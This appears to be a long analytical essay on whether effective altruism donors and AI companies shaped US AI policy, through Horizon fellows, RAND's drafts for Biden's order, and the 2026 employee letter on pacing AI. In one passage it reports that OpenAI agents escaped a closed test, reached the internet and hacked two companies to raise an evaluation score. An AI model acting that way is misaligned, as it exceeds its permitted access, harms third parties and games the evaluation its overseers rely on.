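On the day the shares began trading, Connor Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Williams wants humanists to lead the opposition to the industry instead. The article appeared in the magazine AI Frontiers, which also published Dan Hendrycks's warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy machines. Hendrycks works on AI safety himself, so this is partly a dispute within the safety movement.

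Williams makes two separate complaints. A philosopher who has never met anyone from Anthropic could be willing to hand the future to AI as a matter of belief. The complaint about closeness to Anthropic concerns people's interests, and the wealth held in shares makes it much stronger than it would have been a few years ago.

If a law slowed AI development and cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, the promised gifts would lose about $50 billion in value. A charity hoping for some of that money would have a reason to prefer a milder law, even if nobody at Anthropic ever mentioned the subject. Charities can reduce this conflict of interest by selling donated shares as soon as they get them, but that doesn't help with gifts they are still hoping for.

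Some people in the movement still speak out, which counts against Williams's argument. Coefficient's staff and grantees have publicly criticised the leading companies, and the Astralis Foundation takes no money from those companies or their employees. Toner and McCauley voted to fire Sam Altman, the industry's best-known chief executive. But all of this happened before the companies' employees could give away most of their shares.

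The defence of these ties is that people who worry about AI should work where companies are building it. Open Philanthropy made this case in 2017. It expected industry to become essential for safety research, and argued that if powerful AI came early, OpenAI would have "far more influence over how things play out" than groups that worked only on risk. It was right about OpenAI's importance. It is less clear that safety-minded people gained much influence by being there. The Amodeis left to start a competitor even though they had senior jobs at OpenAI and Karnofsky was on its board.

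The defence also relies on the claim that someone worse will build AI if careful people don't. Altman made this claim about Google in 2015. Musk feared DeepMind, helped found OpenAI, fell out with it and started another AI company in 2023. The claim may be true in any one case, but it can justify a new company every time someone distrusts the existing ones, and each new company gives the others a reason to hurry. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, and it won't slow down much unless the whole industry does. This is much like the race Gebru complained about, though a company that slowed down alone might only let someone less careful take the lead.

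### The same test for both companies

The founders of both companies used the movement by hiring people it had trained and benefiting from its good name, as a hospital does with a medical school. This would be deliberate capture only if they had set out to turn the movement from preventing catastrophes to serving their companies, and had succeeded to a significant extent.

In the published emails, OpenAI's founders want to recruit researchers, impress the public and beat Google. They don't discuss changing what safety researchers elsewhere think or work on. Open Philanthropy itself proposed the largest shift of the movement's money towards OpenAI, and published its reasons. The founders did mislead people at times about openness and the $1 billion. That supports a limited charge that they manipulated recruits, but not the charge that they captured the movement.

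Anthropic is harder to judge than OpenAI because there is no comparable archive of its founders' emails. It would be unfair to OpenAI to treat that lack of evidence as a sign of innocence. The known facts show that Anthropic has many friends in the movement and has been less forthcoming about some of them than it should have been, but they don't show a plan to use the movement for its founders' own ends.

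The founders' pledges to give away 80 percent don't reveal a plan to use the movement either, since a generous founder and a cunning one would both make them. But a pledge the founders can take back gives them more influence over charities hoping for money than a completed gift would. They could give up that influence by irrevocably transferring the shares to independent trustees once the rules allow, which may not be until late 2027 for most of their stock.

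Employees' donations will probably start sooner. Some safety groups will accept them and others will refuse, which will make it possible to compare the two for the first time. If the groups that accept become noticeably gentler towards Anthropic than they were before, and those that refuse do not, Williams will have much better evidence than there is today.

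## Did donors place their own people in government to write AI policy?

In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) relayed the details in a *Fortune* newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was then running Congress's inquiry into AI rules, and his three main allies in it, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State, and for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, both of which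 help write AI law.

The critics Politico cited feared that the fellows would get Congress to worry about distant catastrophes instead of passing rules that would restrict AI companies now. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that the government was restricting AI too much, which he thought protected the big companies from smaller rivals. The big AI companies benefit in both accounts, but the fellows weaken regulation in the first and strengthen it in the second, so evidence for one account is mostly evidence against the other.

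### How a fellow gets to a senator's office

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that has placed people in Washington since 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to get started, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon looks for people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI or biotechnology, and helps them find a host for one or two years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Fellows get ten weeks of part-time training and need no previous policy experience, according to a recruiting notice on a Rutgers careers site. Horizon pays the fellows, and their hosts decide what they do.

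Hosts have good reason to accept. House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, and a fellow costs them nothing.

OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the government's personnel office, describes assignments to and from federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Press accounts usually say that the act allows all these placements, but Congress has its own rules, which appear in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) and in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

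| Where the fellow works | What the fellow may not do | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | Work that benefits the sponsor, directly or indirectly | Nothing official, because the House requires no report of who pays |
| Senate | Work on issues that concern the company or industry paying | The fellow's pay and who supplies it, on forms that POGO found only on paper |
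| Federal agency | Take part in matters in which the fellow or the fellow's employer has a financial interest | Little, because the personnel office keeps no complete record |

The House normally forbids private help with official work because it treats free labour as equivalent to money. It makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give special interests no undue advantage. The manual gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a drug company, keeps paying her while she works for the Science Committee. This is allowed as long as she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

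These rules fit a drug company better than they fit Horizon. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, so it is hard to name an AI bill that would benefit Horizon itself. Good Ventures does care about AI policy, but its link to the fellows is indirect, through its funding of Horizon. The link to Anthropic was more indirect still, through shares that Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures, gave up in 2025. POGO found no rule requiring a fellowship programme to disclose its own funders.

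Horizon's tax filings don't identify all of its donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from such filings, counts $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures supplied 39 percent of that money. Almost three-fifths came through donor-advised funds, which pass on their clients' money without having to name them. Horizon says its many donors span the ideological spectrum, but outsiders can't check whether that is true.

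Agencies are even harder to study. Each agency signs its own agreement with a fellow's employer and can repay all, some or none of the fellow's salary. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors, found that nobody knew how often the government used these assignments. The auditors asked the government's personnel office to collect complete figures, but it refused, partly because of the paperwork.

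Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to infer the missing number. In a July 2024 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he noted that agencies had met all the 180-day deadlines in President Biden's executive order on AI after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. He suggested that outsiders paid by non-profits had done the rest of the work. But he also mentioned more ordinary possible explanations, such as agencies giving existing employees more to do.

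Outside staff are an ordinary part of the American government. The letter also says that the National Science Foundation wanted funding to help support 1,630 positions under the 1970 act. Horizon has placed only about 80 people in total, including those in Congress and at think tanks.

### The nuclear society's fellow

Scientific societies were sending fellows to Washington long before Horizon existed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science lists fellows going back to 1973 and has more than 30 partner organisations. One partner, the American Nuclear Society, paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 to work for a year with the Senate energy committee, where he worked on a large energy bill that would have helped the society's members. The society had lobbied for a measure that became part of the bill, and it publicly endorsed the bill. The committee later hired Reinke.

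POGO thought this appeared to break Senate rules, though it did not accuse the society of using Reinke to manipulate legislation. It also found that hardly anyone was enforcing the rules. Of 230 Senate placements in the association's directory between 2008 and 2018, only 30 percent had both required ethics forms on file. POGO told Congress that about 14 percent of the forms fellows submitted between 2016 and 2018 left out who was paying. POGO also sends fellows to Congress, and publishes a disclosure report for each.

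Horizon is in some ways less compromised than the nuclear society, since it doesn't lobby for bills that its fellows then work on. But its funding is more of a problem, because one couple supplied at least two-fifths of its money in its first years, while the scientific societies have many sponsors with different interests. A single fellow probably also mattered more in Congress than another engineer would have on an energy bill, because very few people there understood AI in 2023.

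In reply to the Washington Examiner, Horizon said that a fellow's host alone decides what the fellow works on, and that Horizon doesn't screen applicants for their opinions. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also hosted fellows. An anonymous source close to Horizon told the paper that some fellows doubt effective altruism, and that some have published essays against its more apocalyptic claims about AI. The essays are public, so the claim about them can be checked.

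Open Philanthropy said it played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. I see no reason to doubt this, but a donor can still influence who is selected through its choice of intermediary. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes both came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had almost entirely funded. People with that background will tend to recognise talent in people who think somewhat as they do, even if everyone at Horizon is trying hard to be fair.

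The fellows' influence can also outlast the fellowship. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic assessment, reported that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. This is slightly awkward in the executive branch, where the personnel office tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on these assignments and says the act isn't meant to help anyone change careers. Helping people change careers is much of what Horizon offers, and its early-2026 notice for a staff job, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, mentions helping talent "transition into the field".

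### RAND's drafts

The best evidence that donor-funded people wrote AI policy concerns RAND, an old and respected research organisation that does much of its work for the government. Shortly before Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told staff that their work had informed new export controls and an important action expected from the White House within a week. Politico reported in December that RAND employees had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4 of the order.

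Section 4 contained the measures that people worried about catastrophe most wanted. It required companies building the most capable models to tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large cluster of AI computers had to report it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to develop safety standards.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million that year, according to Cruz's September letter to Matheny, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Of this, $10.5 million was an October gift for Matheny to spend as he liked. Open Philanthropy says he used it for a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a research fund. The October gift came too late to have paid for much of the drafting, but the other $5.5 million came early enough. In 2024 Open Philanthropy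 gave another $2.5 million on the same terms, praising Matheny's earlier work. By setting so few conditions, it was relying on his judgment. He was free to disagree with Open Philanthropy, but it presumably didn't expect him to.

A RAND spokesman described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also said, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), that it exists to do research on important subjects and share it. The first reply plays down what Politico found, but the second is fair, since governments routinely ask think tanks for drafts.

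Cruz's strongest evidence is his claim that the order included all six recommendations RAND's Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. The match suggests that RAND and the White House wanted the same things. But the order was only six weeks away, so Alstott may have been recommending measures he already knew the White House liked. The drafts are more informative, because somebody in the White House had to receive them and decide to use them.

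Cruz wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. He also points out that Matheny was on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its members have no financial stake in the company, as VentureBeat noted, so Matheny did not stand to get rich from the order. But he did have a conflict of interest, because he was helping the government decide how to regulate AI companies while he had a say in who sat on the board of one of them.

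### Whose order was it?

Donor-funded work clearly went into Section 4. But according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the order also dealt with privacy, discrimination by algorithms, lost jobs, and American innovation and competition. These are not the usual concerns of people who fear extinction, and civil-rights groups and unions advocated on the first three.

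They had rich backers too. Cruz's letter to the science foundation cites an earlier Politico report that Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, had helped pay for associates to work in the White House science office, which was then focused on algorithmic discrimination. So at least two billionaires were paying for people around the same administration, with different subjects in mind. The eventual order contained more than a hundred tasks and looks like the work of a coalition.

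Carpenter and Moss's standard for the capture of an agency requires intent, action and a shift in policy away from the public interest. The case against Open Philanthropy is good on the first two. Open Philanthropy wanted the government to take catastrophic risks from AI more seriously, said so, and paid people who then helped to write rules. A shift is harder to show, because the government had no settled AI policy in 2022 to shift away from. Cruz complains that Congress never expressly enacted the reporting requirements. That is a reasonable constitutional objection, but Congress hadn't enacted a different policy either.

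Nobody has published evidence showing what the White House planned before RAND sent its drafts. If officials had meant to leave AI companies alone and changed their minds after reading the drafts, the donors could deserve much of the credit or blame. But if officials had asked RAND for reporting rules, RAND was working as a contractor.

There was also little secrecy. Cruz's letters cite Horizon's public list of its fellows and Open Philanthropy's own grant pages. The arrangement was still hard to follow, partly because Congress's disclosure rules are weak.

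### Chips for China

The donors' network may have had more effect on export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Matheny founded the Georgetown centre, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he used the 1970 act to bring in Ben Buchanan from the centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan became one of the main designers of the chip restrictions.

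The documents behind the story weaken one common version of the charge, that Moskovitz was paying for Buchanan's work in the White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government repaid it every month. Buchanan told the paper that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

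The Examiner stresses that Anthropic favoured the restrictions and that Moskovitz had invested in the company. But its evidence for Anthropic's support is a letter the company sent after Trump took office in 2025, and Anthropic was still tiny at the end of 2021. It seems unlikely that anyone designed American policy towards China around Anthropic's interests. The paper acknowledges that donors often just support people who already agree with them.

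Horizon's fellows also worked on chip policy. Horizon says one supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another studied them at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office while his staff were drafting letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before foreign ones, and senators put it into their version of the annual defence bill. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the act and got no answer.

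I would not read much into the silence. Export controls had many other supporters, including national-security hawks in both parties who wanted to slow the Chinese military and had no interest in effective altruism. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who agrees with Banks about very little, joined him in the letters about Nvidia. A fellow who knows chips can have real influence on such a bill by improving the drafting or getting it finished sooner, but the senators already wanted it.

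Cruz looked for British influence too. In November 2024 he asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent, FedScoop reported. The centre had planned to co-host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz added that it had testified at a Senate forum and submitted comments on American policy. Testimony and public comments are visible forms of influence, whatever the registration law requires. There are also personal ties in Britain. For example, the deputy director of the government's AI institute joined the board of 80,000 Hours. Such ties show which circles an official moves in, but not that anyone in those circles wrote British policy.

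### Gone within hours

Trump repealed Biden's order a few hours after he returned to the White House in January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. RAND had warned in an April 2024 paper that a new president could overturn it and had advised Congress to consider something more permanent, but Congress passed no such measure before the repeal.

The repeal shows how little the donors had secured, though they may still have had influence in 2023. A captured agency keeps serving the people who captured it after a change of government. This policy depended on one president's willingness to sign it, and the people who had helped to write it could do nothing when the next president disagreed. The chip policy was only slightly more durable, since the Trump administration also rescinded a Biden rule on exports.

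AI companies and their investors have had more money and better access. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's count, more than twice what Horizon received in grants over three years. Only part of that concerned AI, because those companies also lobby on tax, privacy and many other issues. But by 2025 the industry had a political operation aimed specifically at AI laws, with campaign funds of $100 million, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

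Money is also a poor measure of access. In May 2026 Trump dropped an executive order on AI after industry leaders lobbied him against it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, played key roles. Zuckerberg can talk to the president, which is more access than a Horizon fellow has when writing a memo for a senator.

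Yet Fortune (2026) reported that month that the same administration was embracing oversight policies it had once rejected. In January Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at NIST. The policies must have had some appeal of their own, since they came back under a president who owed Moskovitz nothing. But Horizon's fellows and former fellows were in Washington the whole time, so their influence can't be ruled out.

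Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026 and is still recruiting people who can start by August 2027. The rules for fellows have hardly changed since POGO proposed that the House copy the Senate's disclosure forms and that both chambers put them online. Those changes would show voters only that Horizon pays the fellows. To show who funds Horizon, the forms would also have to name the sponsor's main donors.

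## Are the public campaigns to slow or regulate AI secretly coordinated?

Fellows and think tanks try to persuade officials. Other groups, with some of the same donors, try to persuade the public through open letters, videos and political advertising. David Sacks and other critics say these groups only look separate, and that a few rich people direct them.

Every campaign involves coordination. Someone has to draft the letter, collect the names and choose the date, and few people find this sinister when a trade union does it. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, openly lists "Coordinating Policy" among its tasks on its website, along with developing campaign messages that "move people from concern to action".

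Secret direction would mean that a donor decided what supposedly independent groups demanded, and that the groups hid this from the people they asked to sign, give or vote. Good evidence would be a message in which a funder told several groups what to ask for, or a payment that a group left off its list of supporters.

Donors would also struggle to direct some of the campaigners. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, has no obvious influence over the American Federation of Teachers, which endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders also endorsed it, as did the AI-safety groups ControlAI, Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute.

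### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks, then chief AI adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed "propaganda money" from billionaires in effective altruism. His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher who had called EA a Trojan horse. She had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She concluded that people at the top had built the movement.

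Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated. Sacks also needed to show that it had changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But China and the United States differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's grants. Chinese censors control the press, for example, and the two economies have grown at very different rates. It would be more useful to compare American opinion before and after the money arrived, or to look at similar countries that the money never reached.

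For most of the past decade, the donors weren't trying to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, and that making videos for social media is a change of strategy. ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. The videos it paid for on other channels got far more views, with 1.6 million for one collaboration and 1.8 million for a sponsored episode of the popular programme SciShow. This is ordinary advertising as long as viewers know who paid, and a few million views can't explain the opinions of a country of about 340 million people.

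Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't the fears the billionaires talk about. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2025, because in a *Politico* poll reported in September 2026, 63 percent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But by then AI agents had broken into real companies, which gave people a new reason to be afraid that had nothing to do with donors.

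Adelstein also said, rightly, that a risk isn't imaginary just because some wealthy people take it seriously. This applies to the whole dispute. If Moskovitz turned out to have paid for every warning about AI, that would be a reason to check the warnings more carefully, but it wouldn't make them false.

Later accusers have cited bigger numbers. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in public pledges. The *New York Post* presented these totals as spending by "doomers". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *Post*'s account deceptive, and the totals do seem wrong as a measure of spending on AI safety. Coefficient's AI-safety grants up to 2025 are only a fraction of the $5.9 billion, so most of it must have gone to other causes, such as malaria and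 farm animals. The $37.8 billion equals an estimate from earlier in 2026 of what Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to charity in general. The Bull Moose Project's more relevant figure is $611 million for candidates, political non-profits and AI-safety organisations, though even this combines research and political spending.

Sacks's second accusation is that Anthropic is "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Gizmodo reported that he holds the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation. This accusation is that a company spreads fear to hinder smaller competitors, whereas the first was that billionaires spread it because of their ideology. Both could be true, but they need different evidence. To prove the second, Sacks would have to point to a rule that helps Anthropic at the public's expense, such as a licence that only large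 companies could afford, and show that Anthropic helped bring it about.

### A memo in the White House

In late September 2026, a memo about effective altruism (EA) began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who worked outside the White House. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the network's builders. A passage headed "The Anthropic knot" described Amodei's ties to his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky.

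The family ties are real, and all were already public. Calling Amodei a founder of EA is much more doubtful, since he was not among the people who started its organisations and says he isn't a member.

Much of the memo is about why conservatives might dislike effective altruists, which has no bearing on whether anyone secretly directs them. The adviser accused EA of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", a caricature of views that some effective altruists hold openly. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without tying them to Amodei, and mentioned Bankman-Fried without tying him to those subjects.

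### The letter and its organisers

The *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, made a more specific accusation, and one that is easier to check.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" such research.

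Wang (2026) alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that Silicon Valley's effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. He wrote that they had exploited the breach, the letter and a later resignation from Anthropic.

The employees asked only for the means to slow AI development down, so Wang is wrong to write that they called on the government to slow it down. Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Fortune that "they don't want a pause".

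The letter was probably planned before the breach. Getting a thousand people at competing companies to agree on a text in a week is hard, and the letter doesn't mention the breach. If so, the organisers didn't need the breach as a pretext, though they may have been glad of the timing, as any campaigner would be.

Wang also points to two bills introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. Anthropic ranks second among the contributors to Lieu's 2025–26 campaign and first among Obernolte's. These rankings count donations from employees and company political committees, because American companies can't give their own money to candidates for Congress. Lieu and Obernolte had led the House's task force on AI in 2024, which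 gave people at any AI company a reason to support them. Lieu cited the breach as his reason for the bill.

The rest of Wang's case concerns Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, the two non-profits that helped organise the letter. Wang connects them to EA through the past jobs, forum accounts, funders and political donations of the groups and their leaders.

His best evidence is about Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders. Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at an EA Global conference in 2016. He was a director at Longview Philanthropy, the second-largest funder of AI safety, from 2024 to 2025. He also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient. These facts show that Hedley has belonged to the movement, or been close to it, for ten years, but not that anyone in it told him to organise a letter.

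Some of Wang's details don't support his argument. He notes that the Forecasting Research Institute has an account on the EA Forum, but accounts are free and critics of EA have them too. He also mentions that Longview got $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but the fund collapsed more than a year before Hedley became a director.

The case is weaker for Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader. Adler used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute, and Wang calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist" without giving a source. Crawford is best known for promoting technological and industrial progress, so his institute is an unlikely place to find people who want to stop AI. Even if Crawford were an effective altruist, that would be weak evidence of Adler's own views.

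Wang's other evidence about Adler is that he donated to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political committee. Most of the committee's money comes from a non-profit called Public First, and most of Public First's money comes from Anthropic. The donation shows that Adler and Anthropic support some of the same politics. But it can't show that Anthropic was paying Adler, because the money went from him to the committee.

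Encode's funding matters more, because a funder can threaten to stop paying. The supporters listed on Encode's website include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn and Moskovitz now both fund. That list is Wang's only evidence, and it doesn't show that either of them directed the letter. To show that, he would need a grant made for that purpose, a condition attached to a grant, or a witness to a conversation.

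Neither Encode nor Guidelight appears to have answered the article publicly. That tells us little, since small organisations often ignore student newspapers.

### How surprising is a tie to one donor?

Anyone who searches the pasts of people in a small field will find links like Wang's, even if they look impressive together. Suppose that one donor funds 60 percent of the organisations in a field, and that the organisers of a letter have six ties to those organisations between them, through jobs, grants and advisory posts. If the ties are independent, each has a 40 percent chance of leading to an organisation the donor doesn't fund. The chance that all six do is 0.4^6, or about 0.4 percent, so the chance that at least one leads to an organisation the donor funds is about 99.6 percent, even without any plot.

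| Share of organisations the donor funds | One tie | Three ties | Six ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 47% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 94% | 99.6% |

Even several ties to the donor wouldn't be surprising. If the donor's share is 60 percent, the chance that at least three out of six ties are to the donor is about 82 percent.

The calculation assumes that the ties are independent, which they aren't. Someone who meets a grantmaker in one job may get the next job through that person, and Hedley's posts at Longview and the Forecasting Research Institute may well be connected. In the extreme case, where the first tie determines all the others, the six ties count as one and the chance falls to 60 percent. The 60 percent share is also invented. Coefficient supplied about 71 percent of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, but that doesn't mean it funded 71 percent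 of the organisations.

As in the earlier example, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance of a plot, and that a plot would certainly leave a tie. If the chance of finding a tie without a plot is 99.6 percent, finding one leaves the estimate at about 20 percent. The estimate rises to 29 percent if all six ties are really one, and to 35 percent if the six ties are independent and the donor funds only a tenth of the field. A tie to a dominant donor is therefore weaker evidence of a plot than a tie to a minor one, although it looks more sinister.

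Wang also counted links to any of Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Anthropic and the EA Forum, so even more people would have had at least one. A fairer test would trace the same kinds of ties for AI-safety groups that had nothing to do with the letter. If those groups have just as many, the ties can't show who took part in a plan.

### Rivals who signed together

The organisers did not hide who was helping them. On the day the letter came out, Reuters named Guidelight and Encode as its supporters.

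The people who signed the letter worked for different employers. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025 and now works at OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for customers and staff, both endorsed the letter as companies.

Still, Anthropic's employees signed at a much higher rate than anyone else's. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes a count from the evening of the launch, using staff numbers from LinkedIn:

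| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic employees. People who worry about AI may be more likely to choose a job there, or employees may have found it easier to sign after their chief executive did. But 549 people at OpenAI and Google also signed, and Anthropic had no power to make them do so.

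A sceptic could answer that cartels are made up of rivals. The leading companies might all profit from a slowdown that bound everyone, particularly if it kept newcomers out. This is a better argument than Wang's because it relies on what the companies stand to gain, not on where people used to work. One OpenAI employee who signed mentioned that coordinating a slowdown would raise "a host of" antitrust issues. But the employees publicly asked a government to develop the tools, and cartels usually prefer to avoid governments. Whether the result protects the leading companies will depend on the rules, which have not been written yet.

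The signatories also disagreed. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult. Any organiser, hidden or not, could have chosen a vague text so that people who disagreed could all sign it.

Nate Soares of MIRI, himself part of the safety movement, criticized the letter's vagueness and accused its drafters of "softpedaling". The employees wrote of time to "address emerging risks", and Soares suspected the public would think of AI agents hacking companies, while many signers had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought this was the right choice.

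This resembles the double meanings that Gleiberman found in EA's early vocabulary, and it is a more serious charge of concealment than any of Wang's. However, the organisers published personal comments from the signatories further down the same page, so readers could find out what the most worried signatories meant. Some comments were blunt. For example, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

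The people campaigning to slow AI disagree about what to demand, which would be surprising if a few donors directed the whole campaign. At the end of November 2026, Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development and repeated that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". The next day Lifland (2026) responded for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI's development, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the United States to negotiate a slowdown with China. He also thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and that Amodei has paid too little attention to other countries. Conspirators might stage small disagreements to look independent, but this one is about the main demand.

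### The researcher who quit

The resignation Wang described was that of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares vested. He posted that the AI companies were gambling with human survival, and more than a hundred million people saw the post within a day.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, thinks the public got a misleading story. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon belonged to an organised group of AI pessimists before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. By his account, Coxon chose his timing and used his friends' experience with the media, rather than suddenly becoming frightened by his own work.

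If Goertzel has the history right, journalists were wrong to describe a sudden conversion, and knowing that history would have changed how readers understood the resignation. The warning may still be sincere. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt, and giving up unvested shares in Anthropic was an expensive way to make a point. Friends who help someone publicise a resignation are coordinating, but Goertzel would need to find a request or payment from a donor to show that donors directed the effort.

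### What OpenAI's subpoenas turned up

OpenAI had already tried to prove a similar theory using subpoenas, which journalists cannot issue. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing it, the company subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to Particle News, which summarises press reports. Six had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief.

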